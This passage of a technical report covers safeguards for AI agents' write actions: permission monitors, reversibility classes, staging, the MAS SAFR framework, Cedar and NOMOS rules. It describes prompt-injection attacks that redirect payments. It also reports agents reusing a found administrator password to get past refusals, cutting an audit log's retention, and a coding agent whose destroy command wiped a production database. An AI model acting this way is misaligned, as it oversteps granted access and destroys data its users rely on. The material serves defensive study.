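RATION leaves a gap when the user's request omits an important value. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the request doesn't include the recipient, so RATION extracts no limit on who receives the money. A planted message could then redirect the payment using the same tool and amount.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this case. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of narrow permissions. This model sees only the request and a vetted description of the tools, so text planted in an email or a web page can't influence it. Each permission specifies a tool, the kind of effect it may have, and how many times the agent may use it. It also specifies where the value of each sensitive input must come from. The value may have to match the user's own words exactly,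 or appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session. In the bill example, the recipient must come from the file that the user named.

A deterministic monitor then allows a call only if

*stage is right* ∧ *tool and effect match* ∧ *inputs match* ∧ *uses left* > 0,

where ∧ means "and". The stage is the agent's position in the task, so a permission to pay may not become usable until the agent has read the bill. The monitor reserves a use before the call runs. If it can't establish whether the payment went through, it keeps that use reserved, so the agent can't pay twice on one permission.

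Li and colleagues tested the design with four models, though not the newest ones. With Qwen3-max, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to zero, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. These figures can't be used to rank ToolFence against RATION, because the models and attacks differed. On 200 AgentDojo runs, the average time per run rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

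Removing the checks on inputs raised attack success on ASB from 5.1% to 24.0% with another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Knowing who should receive a payment is therefore much more useful than knowing only that the task involves one.

In a separate test, researchers recorded hundreds of proposed actions and added some they had constructed, including repeated payments and actions at the wrong stage. On banking tasks, a rule that checked only the tool accepted 89.3% of the unauthorised proposals. Adding a check on the source of each value reduced this to 84.5%, then the stage check reduced it to 45.2% and the limit on uses to 6.0%. The size of each reduction depends on how many violations of that kind the researchers included. ToolFence accepted every legitimate banking proposal despite the extra checks.

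The five unauthorised proposals that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence verifies that a value came from the user, so this number passed. If someone has already deceived the user, limits based on the user's words will include the false information.

ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks spread instructions across several emails, calendar entries and files. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of the attacks succeeded with ToolFence, down from 76.3% with no defence. Each planted record makes the harmful step look more like a normal part of the work.

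### A level fixed by the organisation

RATION and ToolFence both treat the user's request as trusted. A support agent's user is often a customer, who may ask for a refund but should not decide its size. If the shop passed customers' messages to either system as trusted requests, a customer could authorise a $900 refund just by asking for it.

Alternatively, the organisation can fix levels in advance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes such a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework links each of an agent system's abilities, such as making business transactions, running code or managing files, to risks and controls. The controls have three levels of importance, and those at the top level are compulsory. Khoo and colleagues argue that abilities are a better basis than individual tools, because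 many tools do the same thing and a single tool can do many things.

A risk level fixed for the whole system is easy to audit, and no message to the agent can change it, but it doesn't vary with the task. A support agent that can issue refunds would get the same controls for a question about opening hours as for a recall with 400 refunds. Controls strict enough for the recall will get in the way of the simple question, and staff will be tempted to relax them.

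It makes sense to combine the approaches so that the organisation sets the outer limit for each kind of task and the details of the current task narrow it. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement already combines the policies of a data owner and an agent's builder in this way. The shop could allow refunds up to the price of an order, then use the ticket to identify the order. If the model that reads the ticket makes a mistake, it could still block legitimate work or leave a limit too loose, but it couldn't allow a refund above the shop's own maximum.

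### Changing a level mid-task

Tasks can change while an agent is working on them. An agent dealing with a damaged lamp may discover that the customer also received someone else's parcel. Limits fixed at the start would block the extra work, and tests of ToolFence suggest that this happens often. When the researchers removed its procedure for adding permissions mid-task, the share of ASB tasks that Llama completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence.

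In ToolFence, an agent that lacks a permission can request it but can't grant it to itself. The request goes to the organisation's own software or to a separate reviewing model, which compares the missing permission with the user's original request. The reviewer is instructed to refuse if the agent made up a sensitive value, such as the recipient, or when in doubt. After an approval, the agent has to propose the action again and the monitor rechecks it.

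The agent can't have this power because it reads untrusted content. Text that can persuade an agent to send a refund can also persuade it that the refund limit is too low. RATION's rising thresholds come close to giving the agent this power, since the agent can loosen a limit by trying again.

A separate reviewing model is safer, but Li and colleagues report that it can approve overly broad permissions when an attack makes a harmful step look necessary. ToolFence also stores the general form of an approved permission and reuses it in later sessions with new values. This halved the number of reviews in their test, but it could also repeat a mistaken approval in later tasks.

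For writes that move money or destroy data, the shop should let only a person with authority over the task relax the task's risk level. That person should make the change in the ticket system under their own login, because the agent would treat an approval typed into its conversation as more text to interpret. The change should stay within the shop's outer limit and expire when the task ends. ToolFence similarly treats approvals found in an agent's memory from an earlier task as data that grants no permission.

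Making a task's risk level stricter requires fewer checks than relaxing it, because the usual harm is a delay. The gateway can do it automatically, and the agent may reasonably ask for it when unsure.

### Grading the broken lamp

The shop could begin with three levels.

| Level | Tasks | Writes that may proceed unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Questions about products, delivery or opening hours | A reply to the customer and a note on the ticket |
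| Medium | A problem with one order | Those, changes to that order, and one refund up to the price paid |
| High | Work on several orders, or any task the gateway can't classify | None |

Refunding the lamp is a medium-risk task. The ticket supplies the order number, and the order record supplies the $60 price and the card to refund. None of these values comes from the customer's message. If past tickets for damaged goods rarely needed more than three writes, the gateway can keep its threshold at three writes and hold a fourth for review. These limits allow the status change and the $60 refund, but not an update to all 48,000 orders or a second refund of any amount.

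Suppose the customer then writes that the lamp also scorched a table, and asks for $900. The agent can attach the message to the ticket and request a higher limit. A manager who believes the claim can approve the $900 for that order, if the shop's outer limit allows it. The limits for all other tickets stay the same.

The recall would be a high-risk task with its own ticket. A manager would attach the 400 order numbers, and the agent couldn't send any refunds until a reviewer had approved the list. The reviewer could then relax the restrictions for this ticket to allow one $20 refund on each listed order, with a total budget of $8,000.

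## Judging how much damage one write can do

Within a task, the gateway judges each write by the damage it could do. The simplest estimate is the number of rows the write would change, which the gateway gets by counting the rows in the database that match the condition in the agent's command. For the update to the shop's orders, the count is all 48,000 if the condition leaves out the order number and one if it includes it.

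A count covers only the table the command names. Many databases support cascading deletes, in which deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. They also support triggers, small programs that run whenever a table changes. A command that deletes one customer would get a count of one but might remove hundreds of rows from other tables. The count can also be out of date by the time the command runs, because other users keep changing the data.

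The gateway can get a fuller estimate by rehearsing the command. It opens a transaction, which is a group of commands that the database applies together or not at all, runs the agent's command inside it, examines the result, and rolls everything back. Cascades and triggers run too, so the gateway can measure their effects. It has to check for these separately, because the row count a database returns usually leaves them out. But a rehearsal locks the rows it touches, so rehearsing 48,000 updates could hold up other work. Rolling back also reverses only what happened inside the database, so it can't undo a trigger's message to an outside service.

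Some commands can't be rolled back. In the MySQL and MariaDB databases, dropping (deleting) a table first makes the open transaction permanent. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested this on both, and the table was gone. A gateway that rehearsed the drop would therefore carry it out. PostgreSQL can roll back a dropped table, but it can't drop a whole database inside a transaction. Some tools prevent rehearsal even when the database allows it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested one for SQLite that makes each update permanent before it returns a result.

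The gateway needs a list of commands that are safe to rehearse. It could run the rest on an isolated copy of the database, which is slower but puts no live data at risk.

### What a row count leaves out

Changing one row can do more damage than changing a thousand others. A company can label sensitive data, such as payment records or documents it must keep for a court case, and the gateway can give more weight to writes that affect it. But labels are easily lost when data moves. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team's chat. Unless something has tracked where the summary came from, the gateway treats it as an ordinary message.

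A payment request usually includes the amount, but other writes can move money too. In one task in Kaya and colleagues' study, agents were asked to raise the totals on certain customers' orders by 10%, which makes those customers owe more even though no payment takes place. A rehearsal would catch this if the gateway compared the totals before and after.

Effects on outsiders are harder to estimate because a tool's description may not mention them. Even telling reads from writes takes some care. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a SELECT command, which normally only reads from a database, can call a function that changes data.

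### Five classes of reversibility

The size of a write matters less if someone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, sort agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent's own account can write back a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
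| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; this class includes changes to access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work, as with disclosed information or destroyed data | Never act without explicit authorisation |

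An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognised action counts as R4. The class can depend on the inputs, so one tool may produce both R0 and R4 actions. Waghmare and Sufi intend the classes to be used alongside an estimate of harm, since a restorable change can still do serious damage before anyone undoes it.

They also published a draft registry that assigns classes to 536 tools. To check it, Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The researchers warn that this 50.7% match is not an accuracy figure and doesn't show the classes to be invalid. Sufi was checking his own project, and for 139 of the tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some of the proposals were wrong. Other differences came from unclear boundaries, such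 as whether a possible notification to an outsider counts as disclosure. Until independent reviewers have rated the tools, a company should treat the registry as a starting point and test the tools it uses.

Using reversibility alone to decide when to ask permission would also produce a tiresome number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a policy of asking before any action rated R2 or higher, with extra checks for leaks, on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

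Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, compute a score instead. A person first lists which actions reverse which. Before a write runs, the program searches this list for a sequence of steps π that would undo it, and scores the sequence by its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), for *u* in π.

A step that exactly restores the earlier state scores close to 1. A compensating step loses points for whatever it can't recover, so cancelling a booking might score 0.7 if the cancellation fee counted as a 30% loss. Actions with external side effects score 0. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

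Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The largest gain, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, was for a weaker model at the airline. The largest drop, 0.24, was at the shop. They point out that this score doesn't measure prevented harm, so the refusals may have been more useful than the score shows. Even so, a shop can't refuse all hard-to-reverse writes if its agent has to make some of them.

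### The database damage study

While these methods estimate the damage a write might do, Kaya and colleagues measured the damage that mistakes caused. They examined how much the outcome depended on the model, the safeguards and the database engine (the software that stores the data and runs the commands). They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and tests before the main run.

The first part used scripts, with no AI, to apply 22 typical mistakes to four relational (table-based) engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. One mistake, a setting that deletes data later, applied to none of them.

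In the second part, agents worked on the database of an invented shop. The agents ran on six small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four of these did most of the 9,468 trials. The trials covered nine engines, including PostgreSQL, Kafka, which stores streams of messages, and OpenSearch, a search engine. Some tasks were routine, but others contained hazards. An agent might have to free disk space, clear out the staging data without touching production, or summarise support notes that included a planted instruction to delete orders.

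The researchers marked every 50th production record as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they had tried any undo that the engine offered by default. They compared the data before and after each trial and ignored the agent's own account. Each figure below comes from about 432 trials. "Default" is the login that the engine's quick-start guide provides, and "restricted" is a login with fewer rights.

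| Engine | Any protected record lost, default → restricted | Original records lost, default → restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% → 3.7% | 3.9% → 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% → 0.2% | 1.2% → 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% → 3.7% | 3.2% → 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% → 0.0% | 3.2% → 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% → 0.2% | 11.1% → 0.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% → 5.1% | 4.9% → 4.9% |
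| MySQL | 15.3% → 6.9% | 7.2% → 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5%, no restricted login | about 6%, no restricted login |

The right-hand column leaves out trials that lost only a backup copy of the orders table, which made up 215 of the 392 losses with default logins. In 154 of these 215, the user had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. The agent followed the instruction, so these losses reflect careless instructions more than mistakes by the agent.

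Agents working on Cassandra destroyed protected records in 62 trials, but Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the snapshots undid every loss. ClickHouse keeps dropped tables for 480 seconds by default, which reduced its losses from 68 trials to 17. The researchers tested these recoveries within seconds of the mistake, so a person who noticed a dropped ClickHouse table ten minutes later would have lost it. They added the recovery test after seeing their first results.

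The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With default logins, permanent data loss ranged from 3.0% of trials for Granite-4.1-8B to 16.8% for Gemma-4-12B. The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, was better at ordinary tasks than the smaller models in its family but did not lose less data.

### What permissions and forbidden patterns prevented

Kaya and colleagues based most of the restricted logins on the vendors' advice about least privilege, which means granting only the rights the work requires. These logins could generally add, change and delete rows but could not drop tables. The researchers compared them with a list of forbidden patterns, which blocks a command if its text looks destructive. The table covers the scripted mistakes that caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, counting each mistake once per engine.

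| Mistake | Cases | Stopped by restricted login | Stopped by pattern list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Dropping a table with a found administrator login | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
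| Disguising a command to evade the list | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table in a transaction, then rolling back | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The restricted logins stopped 29 of the 53 cases, the list stopped 38, and the two together stopped 41. The list's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote the list and the mistakes in the same week. The list's rule against updates with no condition would catch the shop's 48,000-row mistake. But an agent could write a condition that matches every row, and only a count or a rehearsal would reliably show the size of that update.

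With live agents, the restricted logins worked where they blocked the operation that caused the damage. On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a database, and removing the right to use them prevented every loss of original records. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, losses of original records barely changed, because the agents could still delete or alter rows. Between a third and a little over half of these losses came from agents that followed the planted instruction. When the restrictions blocked the agent from emptying or dropping a table during the disk-space task, it deleted rows from the same table instead in six of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and eight of 36 on MySQL.

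The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted logins found it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that the database had just refused. The restricted logins worked as designed, but the agents had found a login with more access, as happened at PocketOS.

Unlike the agent at Replit, the agents respected a freeze in all 612 trials where the user told them to change nothing. This was an easy test, however, since the task was only to count some orders.

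### What backups restored, and how far to trust the study

Backups did better than either safeguard. The scripted mistakes caused permanent loss in 68 cases across the four relational engines, and minimal backups made with each vendor's documented tools restored the protected records in all 68. The conditions were ideal, because the researchers made each backup just after loading the data and nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake. In production, the plain file copy they used for SQLite would have lost everything written after the backup. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restoration, so someone would have had to find and delete it.

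Four of the seven hypotheses failed. The researchers expected the scripted mistakes to cause different losses on different engines, but only one of 21 did. They expected agents with restricted logins to use an administrator password they found in a task designed to tempt them. The agents never found it, although they tried to guess other logins in 127 of the task's 288 trials. The researchers also predicted that agents would fail to give a usable account of the damage in more than a quarter of damaging trials. Agents failed in 23.3%, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. Finally, the researchers predicted that agents would follow the planted instruction equally often on every engine. The data couldn't establish this, partly because agents on some engines rarely managed to read the note.

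The three hypotheses that passed also need qualifying. The first was that backups would reduce losses, and testing it amounts to checking that the vendors' instructions work. The second was that restricted logins would beat the pattern list. They did so only for mistaken changes to a table's structure, which those logins forbid by definition. The third was that attempted damage would vary more between engines than between models. It did, by a ratio of 4.1, but the count included deletions and updates that users had asked for, and the result became inconclusive once the researchers corrected for this.

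The percentages don't apply to commercial agents. The models were small and compressed to run on one laptop, and on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey they completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks with default logins. The trials repeated about a dozen kinds of task, too few to confirm statistically that restricted logins reduced the loss of original records on any single engine. Nobody outside the team validated the automatic scoring, and the team makes its own database tool. The explanations for the losses should apply more widely than the rates, because a login with permission to delete rows lets any model delete them.

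### The DataTalks.Club deletion

A backup is no help if the agent can delete it too. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how he lost the database of DataTalks.Club, which he founded and which runs online courses in data engineering. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a different website. The two sites shared a configuration in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. The agent had advised keeping the sites' setups separate, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.

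Terraform keeps a state file, a record of what it has built. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the live platform and began building duplicates. Fortune (2026) also attributes the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old machine. The agent unpacked the archive and restored the old state file without Grigorev noticing, so Terraform's record now covered the live platform. The agent then said it would clean up with Terraform's destroy command, and Grigorev allowed it.

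The command deleted the database, the servers, the network and every automated snapshot. Staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

Terraform has its own dry run, a plan that lists what a command would create or delete. The live database would have been on that list. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

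The deleted snapshots were under the same control as the database, so one command could remove both. Neither the agent nor its owner could reach the copy that survived, and the same was true at PocketOS. Grigorev has since put backups outside Terraform's control, in storage that keeps old versions of deleted files. He has also switched on deletion protection, though he acknowledges that someone could still remove it from the command line. An agent with an administrator's credential could do the same, so the safest place for a backup is a separate account whose credentials never reach the agent's machine.

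Grigorev also has a program that builds a new database from the backup every night and runs a query on it. A gateway should lower its damage estimate because of a backup only if the agent's credential can't delete the backup and a recent test has restored it.

### Making a write easier to undo

A company can also lower the estimate by changing how its systems carry out writes. The simplest change is to delay deletion, as Railway now does for 48 hours. The delay has to be longer than the company takes to notice a mistake, and the agent must not be able to shorten it. ClickHouse delays deletion by 480 seconds but accepts a command that skips the delay. In Kaya and colleagues' study, one agent asked to free disk space cut Kafka's retention period for an audit log from seven days to four.

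Delayed deletion doesn't protect overwritten data, but the gateway can do so by saving the old values first. Restoring those values can erase later changes. When Waghmare and Sufi undid an agent's edit by putting back a saved copy of the whole file, they erased a colleague's later changes in every test that included some. For a database, they used a conditional reversal, which restores the old value only if the row still holds what the agent wrote, so any newer value stays in place.

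Staging keeps changes provisional until the task is finished. In Chen and colleagues' Cordon, the agent edits a shadow copy of the data, while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole. Let *W* and *D* be the writes and deletions, *E* the outside actions, and *C* the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at that moment. A task *T* can take effect only under three conditions:

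commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

In words, the task must satisfy the rules, its outside actions must still be waiting, and its changes to data must be reversible. If the check fails, Cordon discards the changes and blocks the outbox. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. It stopped all 45, while their versions of existing defences stopped 14. They chose effects that become apparent only across several steps, which suits a check on the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a similar design, but its tests measured how well agents did their tasks, not damage.

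Staging is less useful when the agent needs a real result to continue, such as a confirmation that a payment has gone through. Once an action has left the outbox, the company can only compensate for it, for instance by asking a customer to return a mistaken refund. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that payments often cannot be literally undone. It found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that if a record turns out to be bad, the company can find the actions that depended on it.

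*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changes to the tools, such as adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end, can make an action easier to undo, and that a better model or prompt can't. This is true of actions already taken, but a better model may take fewer actions that need undoing.

### The shop's five writes

The grades below assume that customers can't see an order's status and that changing it sends no email.

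| Write | Size | Recovery | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark one order as damaged | 1 row | R1: the gateway restores the saved status | Close to nothing |
| Refund $60 | $60 to one customer | R3: the customer has to return the money | Small |
| Refund $900 | $900, which is $840 above the price | R3: as above, with more to recover | Moderate |
| Update all orders | 48,000 rows | R1 if the gateway saved every old status; otherwise R3, from a backup | Very high |
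| Send 400 refunds of $20 | $20 each, $8,000 in total | R3: up to 400 customers have to return money | Small for each, high together |

Saving the old statuses makes the 48,000-row update easier to reverse, but the damage estimate stays high because staff could act on the wrong statuses before the old ones are restored. Holding refunds in an outbox for an hour would make them all R1 until release, because staff could cancel them without contacting anyone. It would also put the 400 small refunds in one place, where the gateway could add them up before any money left. Without an outbox, the gateway would estimate each refund at $20 and need a budget to track the total.

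## Deciding whether to allow, refuse or hold a write

The gateway needs a fixed rule for turning the task's level and the write's damage estimate into a decision. For the shop, a small grid is enough.

| Estimated damage | Low-risk task | Medium-risk task | High-risk task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to nothing | Allow | Allow | Hold |
| Small | Refuse | Allow | Hold |
| Moderate | Refuse | Hold | Hold |
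| Very high | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The gateway refuses some writes in a low-risk task that it would hold for review in a high-risk one. A question about opening hours, for example, gives the agent no reason to move money, so a refund during that task is probably a mistake or an attack, and a reviewer would learn little by looking at it. If the customer also has a broken lamp, the shop can open a second ticket with its own risk level. The gateway refuses every write in the bottom row because staff who need to change all 48,000 orders can do it under their own logins.

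The grid only applies to writes that the policy permits in the first place. The gateway should therefore work in this order:

1. Refuse the write if the gateway can't put it into typed form or can't establish the facts it needs.
2. Refuse it if any rule forbids it, even if another rule permits it.
3. Refuse it if no rule permits it.
4. Otherwise, look up the answer in the grid.

Because refusals override permissions, someone who adds a broad permission can't accidentally cancel a prohibition. Under the third step, a newly connected tool can do nothing until someone writes a rule for it.

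Suppose the shop permits changes to the order on the ticket and one refund on that order, up to an outer limit of $1,000, and forbids any command that changes other orders. The lamp task is medium-risk, so the gateway decides on the five writes as follows.

| Write | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as damaged | Permitted, with damage close to nothing | Allow |
| Refund $60 | Permitted, with small damage | Allow |
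| Refund $900 | Within the outer limit, with moderate damage | Hold |
| Update all 48,000 orders | The ban on changing other orders | Refuse |
| Send 400 refunds of $20 | No permission for other orders, or for a second refund on this one | Refuse all but one at most |

One $20 refund could get through if it went to the lamp's own order, and it would use up the permission.

### Singapore's framework for financial agents

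On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), that describes a similar decision step for banks. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Fintech News Singapore reports that the paper concerns agents that act on their own, for instance by starting payments or approving credit, and not those that only advise staff.

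SAFR is a specification that each institution can build into its own systems. It is not regulatory guidance, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it doesn't set supervisory expectations or indicate what future guidance will contain.

Another law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), describes four components. Before acting, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The agent identity component then checks that the action comes from an agent in the institution's register. The controls repository supplies the applicable rules, which may come from regulation, company policy, product terms or a user's instructions. The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and picks one of four outcomes, and the audit log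 records the decision.

Three of the outcomes match the shop's. Deny means refuse, auto-execute means allow, and escalate means hold the action for a person. The fourth, observe, lets the action proceed but flags it for review. This would suit the change of status on the lamp order, since a supervisor could review a day's changes and reverse any mistakes. It would be a poor choice for a refund, because the money would be gone before anyone saw the flag.

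*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that guide the engine's choice: reversibility, the money at stake, the severity for customers, regulatory sensitivity, and whether the action is new or abnormal. The first three resemble the shop's damage estimate. Regulatory sensitivity is a useful addition because a filing to a regulator may move no money and still deserve a review. Abnormality is harder to use because the institution first needs a record of normal activity.

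The envelope's obvious weakness is that the agent fills it in. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that a skilled prompt injection could produce a false but internally consistent account of the agent's steps. His remedy is an independent record of API traffic, and his employer, Treblle, sells software that makes such records. Despite this commercial interest, he is right that a gateway shouldn't rely on the agent for the facts it checks.

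### A refund rule in Cedar

SAFR leaves the wording of the rules to each institution. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, uses the Cedar language for its rules. A rule for the shop's refunds could look like this, with the gateway's address shortened.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
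)
when {
  context.input.amount_cents <= 6000
};
```

- `permit` makes this a permission. A prohibition would begin with `forbid`.
- The `principal` line covers the caller. It accepts any caller the gateway has recognised through OAuth, a common system of login tokens.
- The `action` line limits the rule to one tool, the refund tool in a group called Payments.
- The `resource` line limits it to calls that arrive at this gateway.
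- The `when` block adds a condition. `context.input` holds the inputs of the tool call, and the amount is in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers. The limit is therefore $60.

A fixed refund limit of $60 suits the lamp but would also allow a $60 refund on a $20 order. Cedar could instead compare the refund with the price paid, provided the price comes from the shop's records. If the agent supplied the price as an input to the tool, it could overstate the price and get a larger refund approved.

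Cedar applies the middle two steps of the shop's order by itself, but it returns only allow or deny, so the gateway has to determine when to hold a write. For example, if Cedar denies the $900 refund, the gateway can send a second request to check whether the refund would be allowed with a manager's approval, under a second rule written for that case. If so, the gateway holds the refund. Otherwise, it refuses the refund.

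Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate, perhaps because a field is missing. Skipping a permission is harmless because it grants nothing, but skipping a prohibition can let through a write that the rule was meant to block. Checking the rules against a description of the tools' inputs before use catches many of these mistakes. It's also safer to write an important limit as a condition of the permission, as above, than as a separate prohibition.

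### NOMOS and the company handbook

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that takes an existing policy written for employees, such as a company's refund policy, and turns it into rules for a gate in front of an agent's tools. An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses, and a language model drafts rules for each clause using a list of conditions that a person has prepared. The model goes through the policy five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules produced in at least three of the five attempts.

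Before that vote, the compiler checks whether each draft could work. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. The compiler detected the conflict and removed those two tools from the rule. Other drafts would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight.

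These checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 drafts for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. In a separate run without the checks or the vote, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so using a better model to draft the rules would not remove the need for the checks. Two rules can each pass the checks and still block each other.

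A rule can run exactly as written and still misstate the policy it came from. For a telecoms company, an instruction to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over old conversations. This rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. The shop could replay a new policy over its old tickets in the same way before enforcing it.

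The finished gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get a write through by claiming that the customer agreed. A customer's approval covers one write, and a retry needs a new approval. The compiler expresses approvals as preconditions where it can, because a precondition blocks a write until a fact is established. A prohibition would let the write through if the fact were missing, much like a skipped rule in Cedar.

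### What the compiled rules blocked

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with its own written policies. They ran the agent on a small open-weight model and counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules.

| Without the gate → with it | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| Writes carried out | 353 → 116 | 611 → 582 |
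| Tasks completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

Neither change in completed tasks is statistically significant on a single attempt, though the airline agent became significantly more consistent over two to four attempts. The starting violation rates depend on a disputed reading of the policy. Most violations were writes without the customer's prior approval, and the hand-written rules required a separate approval for each write. If one "yes" may cover several changes announced together, the violation rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer, which is a smaller reduction than under the stricter reading but still a large one.

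Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks, so violations of a clause without a rule can get through. The shop's order would instead refuse a write that no rule covers. That is safer, but someone has to write permissions for all the ordinary work.

Some refusals were also wrong. The airline policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights but permits a change of cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule refused both. Yu and colleagues examined 109 refusals in conversations that had ended successfully and identified four as false, all from this rule. Whether another 48 were false depends on whether the airline meant to let one approval cover several writes.

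Much more legitimate work was lost on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark that AgentCap and RATION also used. The benchmark has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one for each of its four kinds of work.

| Without the gate → with it | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
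| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The rules mostly refused writes to targets, such as recipients, that the user hadn't named. On Slack, an agent often has to take a name or web address from one message and use it in another, so the rule blocked most legitimate work along with the attacks. In banking, a similar rule refused to pay a bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ToolFence would handle this by letting the user name the file as a trusted source in the request.

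In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The policy allowed payments to known recipients. The result for banking is still zero because the benchmark counted only whether the attacker's own goals were met.

### A model as the judge

It is hard to write rules for questions such as whether a scorched table justifies $840 in compensation. A language model can at least take the complaint into account. Yu and colleagues built a language-model judge that reads the whole conversation before each write and decides whether the write complies. They modelled it on an earlier system called PolicyGuard.

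Agents completed about the same share of the airline tasks with the judge (47.2%) as with the compiled rules (47.6%). An average run took 37.1 seconds with the judge, 21.3 with the rules and 20.1 with neither. The rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. The judge's quality depended heavily on the model behind it. With a smaller local model as the judge, agents completed only 16.0% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32.0% under the rules.

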